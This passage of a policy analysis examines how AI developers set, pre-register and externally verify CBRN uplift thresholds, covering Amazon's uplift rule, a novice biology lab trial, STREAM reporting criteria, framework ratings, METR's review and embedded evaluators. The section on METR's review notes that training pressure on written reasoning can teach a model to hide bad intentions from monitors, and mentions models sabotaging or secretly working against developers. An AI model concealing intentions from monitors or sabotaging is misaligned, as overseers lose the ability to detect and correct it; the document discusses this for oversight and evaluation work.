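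Criteria fixed in advance also need to be detailed. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments for signs of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Similarly, announcing which tests a developer will run probably does little to prevent a skewed evaluation unless the developer also specifies how it will interpret the results.

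### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Amazon has published one of the most complete decision rules for a CBRN uplift trial. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used it to test an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains. They invited more than 7,000 people and had 527 usable participant teams. They also describe these as 527 participants, so a team was apparently one person, but the group sizes they list add up to 531. In most domains, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it.

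Participants in three groups planned a hypothetical attack. One group used only a search engine, and another had the model from the beginning. The third used only a search engine on the first day, then returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. This allowed Amazon to measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

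At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations marked each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. They scored individual stages for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and estimated how likely the whole plan was to work. Under Amazon's rule, the model provides material uplift if at least one of these scores meets both of the following conditions:

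- The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the scale, for example ten percentage points on a score from 0 to 100%.

The score has to meet both conditions twice, once for writing a plan and once for revising one. Amazon also set three supporting criteria, all of which the model must exceed for an overall finding of uplift. The table gives the results, with Amazon's cut-offs in brackets.

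| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert level (10%) | Contained technical instruction (70%) | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96.0% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96.0% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97.0% | 8% (17%) | Not measured |

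Only the radiological result met the full rule. Amazon responded by adding training data to address this kind of misuse and updating the filter that screens the model's conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds on retesting, but they give no scores or number of participants for the retest, and a trial with fewer people could miss the same uplift. Even so, Amazon applied a strict rule, published the unfavorable result and changed the model before release.

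### What Amazon's rule can miss

The rule gives strong protection against false alarms and weaker protection against missed dangers. Suppose that the correction covers 25 comparisons, so that each one needs a significance level of 0.2% instead of 5%. A comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at 5% has only about a 39% chance at 0.2%. If the improvement has to appear in two independent comparisons, the chance of detecting it in both is

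0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.15

The real chance would be higher, because a dangerous model would probably raise several scores and any one of them can trigger the rule. But a finding of "no material uplift" can't rule out uplift the way a narrow interval below a fixed margin could.

The rule requiring a gain of 10% of the scale can miss large relative increases when success is rare. Technical experts gave the assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the unassisted plans had no chance, the gain would have been only 2.6 points. A model could multiply a small chance of disaster by five and stay far below ten points. Other scores in the biological trial could have risen enough to trigger the rule, but not the score most closely related to the harm that Amazon cares about.

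The cut-offs for the estimated chances of success come from records of past plots. Chemical plots led to the use of a weapon in 214 of 387 cases, so the chemical cut-off was 55%. Radiological plots did so in 3 of 42 cases, so the radiological cut-off was 7%. The assisted chemical plans had an estimated 11% chance of success, which would have exceeded the radiological cut-off. This method sets the highest bar in the domain where people have most often succeeded without AI, although it is reasonable to ask whether a novice with the model could do as well as past plotters.

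Amazon also used the lower of the two expert panels' averages. For mass casualties from the biological plans, the operational specialists' average was 19.6%, above both the technical experts' 2.6% and the 4% cut-off. Using the lower figure further reduces the chance of finding uplift, although the technical experts may have noticed scientific mistakes that the operational specialists missed.

The cut-offs of 10% for expert-level ratings and 70% for technical instruction came from discussions with experts. The model exceeded both in every domain, so neither distinguished between domains. They still mattered to the overall finding because Amazon requires all its criteria to be met together. A 70% cut-off for expert-level ratings would have been less cautious, since the radiological result of 68% would have fallen short.

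One part of the design would instead exaggerate the model's help with revision. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement that day could have come from the model or from four more hours of work. Participants who wrote plans from scratch did have a proper control group, and Amazon requires uplift in both comparisons, so extra time alone could not produce a finding.

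Gupta and colleagues call their criteria pre-specified and advise others to define criteria before collecting data. They do not cite a public registration or give the date they fixed the numbers. They may well have fixed them before collecting data, but readers have to take their word for it, as with Anthropic's pre-registered marks.

### A laboratory trial with a stated endpoint

Unlike Amazon's trial, another from the same period has a public record. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it, so it is probably the larger study that Anthropic co-sponsored after its 2024 pilot. The researchers registered the trial before participants began, and a detailed analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who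 had used AI.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five harmless tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. Of these, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all three.

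The trial produced many other results, and the table shows how different the story could have been with another choice of headline.

| Result | Internet only | With AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Registered primary endpoint |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | Secondary, just short of significance |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | Supporting analysis, significant |
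| Success on a typical task | 1 | About 1.4 times as likely | Calculated after the fact, 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Someone could have led with the third row to show that AI is dangerous, or with the first to show that it is safe. Hong and colleagues had named the primary endpoint in advance, so they had to lead with that, and they labelled the 1.4 as a later addition. The later estimate is still useful because it combines information from all five tasks and suggests that the models probably helped somewhat, even though few people finished the core sequence.

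The primary result, 5.2% against 6.6%, is much weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were far harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

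That interval lies below Anthropic's ceiling of 2.8×, which Anthropic derived for a "real-world" trial. Under a rule that required the whole interval to be below 2.8, this trial would have passed, but with a margin of 2× it would have failed. Nobody registered either margin, so anyone who picks one now already knows the answer it will give. (The result would not transfer neatly to a weapons threshold anyway, since the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, and newer models are more capable.)

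Hong and colleagues also show how to change a rule without choosing the result. On the second day, they added an easier standard for moving on from the first task because too few people were passing. After the trial ended, they cut the success mark for one task to a fifth of its original value because the materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one that works better for small numbers. They disclosed all three changes. They made the last two before they knew who had used AI, so they could not tell which group a lower mark would favour.

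Developers could copy this for any trial with a control group. For example, if Deloitte had to revise its marking scheme, it could do so before learning which plans came from people with access to the model. This is harder when only the model takes the test, because every answer comes from the model. A developer could still use an older model's answers to settle any changes to the marking scheme before marking the new model's.

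The low completion rate suggests that a developer should also record in advance when a trial counts as uninformative. The developer could commit to treating the model as in the middle zone if, for example, fewer than 10% or more than 80% of the control group succeed. Without such a rule, a trial that is too hard for everyone looks like evidence that the model is safe.

### Warning levels between thresholds

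If a threshold describes a complete weapon, a model can become steadily more useful for a long time without crossing it. Some critics therefore want developers to keep these thresholds and add lower warning levels based on measurable results, such as how much time the model saves at a difficult stage or how often experts have to correct it. When a model reached one of these levels, the developer would apply the protection stated for it, even if nobody could show that the model helps with the whole process.

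This would partly reverse the way missing evidence favors a verdict of "not crossed". If a model removes one serious bottleneck, the developer would have to act or explain why not, instead of pointing to one that remains.

Developers already have some of what they need to fix criteria in advance. Google DeepMind has tracked levels and alert thresholds, and Anthropic had a mark for critical failures in the expert virology trial. Anthropic could have promised an outside review of its biology evidence whenever a model passed that mark. The promise would have applied to Mythos Preview if the trials were comparable, whatever Anthropic concluded about the higher threshold. At a more demanding level, Anthropic could limit virology requests from ordinary users if non-specialists with the model did as well as specialists in a trial with at least thirty teams. Under a rule like that, users could predict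 when limits would apply, and Anthropic would need a reason to lift them.

More levels would also mean more false alarms. With ten independent levels, each with a 5% chance of being triggered wrongly, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. That is tolerable if the lowest levels trigger minor steps such as further tests, but it would be a serious nuisance if each level blocked biology questions as broadly as Fable 5 did at launch. Developers would also have to pick the right bottlenecks, since a model adds little danger by removing an obstacle that most attackers can already get past.

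### Notice before a change

Developers can change warning levels just as they can change other thresholds, so a rule about amendments has to cover them. Anthropic's policy allows changes without advance notice. A notice period would give outsiders time to object before a developer relies on the new text to release a model.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, and released Opus 4 on May 22. If the change had required 30 days' notice, it would not have taken effect until June 13. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for the first 22 days after release, delay the release, or publicly admit an exception. In each case, outsiders would have known more than they do now about whether Anthropic was complying.

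The delay should apply only to looser rules, because there is no reason to make a company wait to add protection. Some revisions loosen one part of a rule and tighten another, like Anthropic's May 2026 wording for novel weapons. For these, a developer could judge each new model under both the old and new wordings until the notice period ends. Readers would then know whether Mythos 5 had met the February wording. This would add little work, because much of the evidence would be the same.

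A notice period has drawbacks. A company that finds a mistake in its rule has to keep following it for a month, and a company that knows a stricter rule is coming may rush to release a model before it takes effect. An emergency exception could let companies correct mistakes sooner, provided that they have to announce each use of it and explain why the change could not wait.

### Rules that are outdated, secret or too lax

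Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because the best tests kept changing. This is a real problem, and the laboratory trial shows that even careful researchers can badly misjudge how hard a task will be. But a company can still fix its rules in advance and replace them when they become outdated. It can record the new rule before testing the next model and report the current model's result under both the old and new rules. This would prevent it from changing the rule and the verdict together without anyone noticing.

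A detailed criterion could also help an attacker by showing which abilities matter most or how far a model has come. As with the date of a cut-off, this is a weak reason to hide a ratio or a sample size, and both Anthropic and Amazon have published such numbers. For the sensitive parts, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing any word of the document changes the code. Outsiders can't learn anything useful about the contents from the code, but if they later see the document, they can confirm that it is the original. The developer would have to publish only one code per evaluation, or it could prepare several rules and later reveal the most convenient.

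Secrecy also weakens one of the main arguments against registration. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out that researchers can expose unpublished results by releasing their data and materials, with or without a registered plan. That works when anyone can rerun the analysis, but the data from a CBRN trial may include hundreds of attack plans that nobody should publish. These trials therefore have to rely more on a rule written and dated in advance.

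*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the possibility that preregistration makes researchers more attached to their predictions and biases how they read the results. A developer can reduce this risk by recording what it will do after each possible score, without predicting the score.

A rule set before a trial can still be too lax. Anthropic published its 5× bar before the Claude 4 results, yet probably no model could have reached it in that trial. A developer can catch errors like this before recruiting anyone by working out what a perfect model would score. It can also simulate results for a clearly dangerous model and check how often they would trigger the rule. If a model that triples novices' chances of success would trigger the rule only 15% of the time, the developer needs a larger trial or a lower bar.

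These checks do not establish how much uplift is acceptable. A company that sincerely believes 2.8× is tolerable and one that wants an easy pass could record the same threshold on the same day, so a reader could not infer a company's motive from the date.

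## Outside checks on thresholds and verdicts

A rule written in advance helps only if somebody outside the company can compare it with what the company then did. An outsider can check whether the report on a model is complete, whether the developer ran its tests well, whether the verdict follows from the results, and whether the threshold is acceptable. A developer can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, Anthropic could describe its uplift trial fully, run it well and apply the 2.8× ceiling correctly, but the ceiling might still allow too much risk.

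The table shows how far each kind of check goes.

| Check | Is the report complete? | Were the tests run well? | Does the verdict follow? | Is the threshold acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Yes | Gives readers the facts to judge | Gives readers the facts to judge | No |
| Rating of safety frameworks | No | No | No | Only whether the company justifies it |
| Independent review of a risk report | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only if the reviewer's task includes it |
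| Embedded evaluators | Yes, with enough access | Yes, with enough access | Yes | Only if their task includes it |
| Legal duty to publish and follow a framework | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly no |

### What a complete report contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise.

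Many of the criteria cover basic facts, such as the number of questions, the version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the margin of error. Others address thresholds set after the fact. A developer has to state which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after running the test. It also has to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this publicly or with a credible third party. Two more criteria cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results.

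In McCaslin and colleagues' example of a good answer, the developer of an imaginary model tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is raising novices' scores by at least 30 percentage points. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 raised the average by 38 points and Sonnet 4 by 17, so only Opus 4 would have met that condition. OpenAI's report on Astra had no rule of this kind.

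STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test. Its first version also applies only to benchmarks, apart from some preliminary guidance on human uplift trials. It therefore does little to settle the argument about the 2.8× ceiling, which came from an uplift trial.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of STREAM's authors scored the reports, settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so low scores indicate omissions rather than broken promises.

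Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. These totals combine the best results across all the reports, and no single test came close to them. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the verdict. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how the results would combine to raise the risk rating. The comparison recommends that developers register in advance an indicative set of results that would raise the rating, which they could depart from if they learned something new.

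Two examples show how an omission can mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, which SecureBio published after OpenAI's report came out, but a note about the easier format would have warned readers.

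Both omissions made a model look less capable or less improved than it was. The reviewers picked these examples to illustrate their criteria, so the examples are not evidence of a general pattern. The reviewers think reporting has become more detailed over time. OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra, which explains most of its thresholds, would probably do better on the criteria about interpretation.

### Rating the frameworks

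A complete report can still apply a poorly justified threshold, and the justification belongs in the safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase like "may consider".

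Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have managed risk for decades. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3.0 has since replaced.

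The criteria on risk tolerance matter most for CBRN thresholds. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, and it should be the reason a threshold is set where it is. Anthropic scored 25% for describing its tolerance in words and 0% on both criteria for putting it in numbers. The easier of the two requires a described scenario with a probability, while the harder requires a figure for severity multiplied by a figure for probability.

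Anthropic was typical of the 12 companies. None scored above 10% on the easier criterion, and all scored zero on the harder one. OpenAI earned its 10% by defining severe harm partly in numbers, but it did not state how likely such harm could be before the risk became unacceptable. Google DeepMind was the only company to score above zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance, and it scored 10%.

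### What a tolerance in numbers would look like

A company could write, for example, that its models may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. That would satisfy the easier criterion. Multiplying the two numbers gives ten expected deaths a year, which would satisfy the harder one. But a 1 in 10 chance per year of an attack that kills 100 people gives the same product, so a company that considers huge disasters especially bad would need a separate limit for them.

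These numbers are invented, but they show how a tolerance could produce an evaluation threshold. Let *b* be the yearly chance of the attack without the model, *r* the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, and *T* the most added risk that the company accepts. The added risk is *b*(*r* − 1), so the highest acceptable ratio is

*r* = 1 + *T*/*b*

The table uses a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

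| Yearly chance of the attack without the model | Highest acceptable ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 18,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 5.0 |

With this tolerance, Anthropic's 2.8× ceiling would be right only if the existing risk were about 1 in 18,000 a year. The formula also assumes that every attacker uses the model, that no safeguard stops them, and that a ratio measured in a trial also holds in real attacks. None of these assumptions is quite true, and good safeguards would justify a higher ceiling. But outsiders could dispute each assumption separately, which they can't do when given only the 2.8× figure.

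Anthropic believes that solid statistics on this risk don't exist, and it is probably right. A company could still publish a range of estimates. If it thought the existing risk was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000, the ceiling would be between 1.5× and 6×. Both of Anthropic's cut-offs fall within that range of ceilings, so readers would see how much the ceiling depends on the estimate of existing risk.

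The ratings don't show whether a threshold is too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. They also score only what the frameworks promise, so their rankings can differ from those of other raters. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses an interest in the results, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

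### What a reviewer can see and publish

An independent reviewer can examine evidence that the public never sees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how such a review worked for Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic's report did not cover help with biological weapons, but a CBRN review could follow the same procedure.

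The official review began on August 20, 2025. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability.

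METR then wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

Anthropic first reported that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its evidence.

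METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. But METR could not publish the answers to its list of assumptions, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the models' effective compute.

METR was free to comment on what Anthropic had removed from the public report. It judged the redactions reasonable and said that the removed information that mattered to its conclusions was about differences between successive models. Readers therefore know roughly what was removed and that someone outside the company has seen it.

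This arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill. SaferAI rated 12 companies on whether they had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all 12 scored zero. METR's review also came out five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, too late to affect the release decision.

For a CBRN threshold, a reviewer could ask the company to confirm that nobody had seen scores from any version of the model before the cut-offs were final, and that nobody dropped a test or changed its marking scheme after seeing a result. Interviews with the people who ran the trial would help check the answers. The reviewer could publish all of this without describing any weapons tasks.

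### Outside reviews of CBRN verdicts

Most outside work on CBRN verdicts has been testing by government bodies and organisations such as SecureBio. Outside testers can discover that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but they don't necessarily examine how the developer chose its cut-offs or weighed the results.

The closest CBRN equivalent to METR's review is the outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological verdict on Mythos 5.1. The assessors accepted the verdict but criticised the evidence for it.

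### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who arrives after the tests has to reconstruct how the company made its decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier in development and risks that come from a company's procedures. Apollo tests AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from the idea. Still, the argument applies well to thresholds, because a company usually sets them before the final version of the model exists.

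Anthropic has started to keep its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio is the most obvious candidate for checking CBRN verdicts because of its expertise in biology.

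OpenAI has gone less far. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of this work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord on outside auditors that AI companies had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz found this plausible and hoped the first phase would lead to fuller access.

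Access to documents is of limited use to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries CNBC's reporting, describes a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the employees violated its rules on sensitive information, and it disputes that staff have reason to fear working with evaluators. Whoever is right, a company that wants credible reviews needs clear rules on what its staff may tell a reviewer.

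Embedded evaluators also need a clear task. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report the results publicly. Apollo has in mind models that secretly work against their developers, but the method would suit CBRN verdicts too. Evaluators could test a developer's claim that its model cannot replace a specialist, and they could use dated files to check its claim that it chose the cut-off before seeing any scores. But if their task includes only such claims, they may never ask whether the cut-off allows too much risk.

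### What the law adds

Companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements more easily than they can escape legal duties. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is still unclear.

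The law's fines encourage a company to keep its promises, but also to make ones that are easy to keep. A company can avoid fines by setting a very high threshold and following it. Vague wording also protects it, because a court would struggle to decide whether a model "significantly" helps someone make a weapon. A precise evaluation threshold with a stated consequence would be much easier to enforce, so the law may discourage companies from writing the detailed criteria that would make verdicts easier to check.

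The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. This goes further than requiring a company to follow its own framework, because the criteria come from outside the company. An official could use them to notice that a framework has no clear risk tolerance. To object that an uplift of 2.8× is too high, the official would also need a view on how much uplift is acceptable.

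Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance alongside their better-known frameworks. Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic's voluntary policy the more comprehensive of its two documents. If a company's two documents set different thresholds, it may matter a great deal which one the law treats as the framework, because the company could break a strict promise in the voluntary document and still comply with a looser promise in the legal one.

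### Secrecy, money and scarce expertise

The most serious objection to outside checks is that a full account of a CBRN test could help someone build a weapon, and even a sample question may reveal too much. STREAM allows a developer to leave out hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question and still show how difficult it is.

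Readers therefore have to trust the independent body instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the body has no stake in the release and describes what it checked. Readers would learn very little from a statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation", but METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions explained what kind of information was missing and whether it affected the conclusion.

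Financial ties are another difficulty. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but a valuable partnership gives it a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

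Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would remove the fee, but the evaluators would still depend on the developer for access, which it could decline to renew. A common fund that all developers pay into, with someone else choosing the evaluators, would deal with both problems better, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract or punish a strict one by hiring a rival.

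There may also be too few people who can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His objection is fair for an audit of the whole company, but checking a single CBRN verdict is a much smaller job. Six people with the right expertise could probably examine one uplift trial quite thoroughly.

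The right expertise is harder to find. Few people combine knowledge of biological weapons, language models and trial design, so the same organisations often appear in different roles. SecureBio wrote three of the biological tests that Anthropic used for Opus 4, and Faculty, the Accenture business that leads its evaluation work, helped to create another. Both may now have to judge tests that they designed. Four of STREAM's eight authors are staff of METR or SecureBio.

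People who review a test they wrote know its weaknesses best, but they may be slow to conclude that it measures the wrong thing. A developer could reduce this problem by having SecureBio review tests that others wrote and asking biologists and statisticians from outside AI to review SecureBio's. A statistician could have questioned Anthropic's 5× bar without expertise in weapons.
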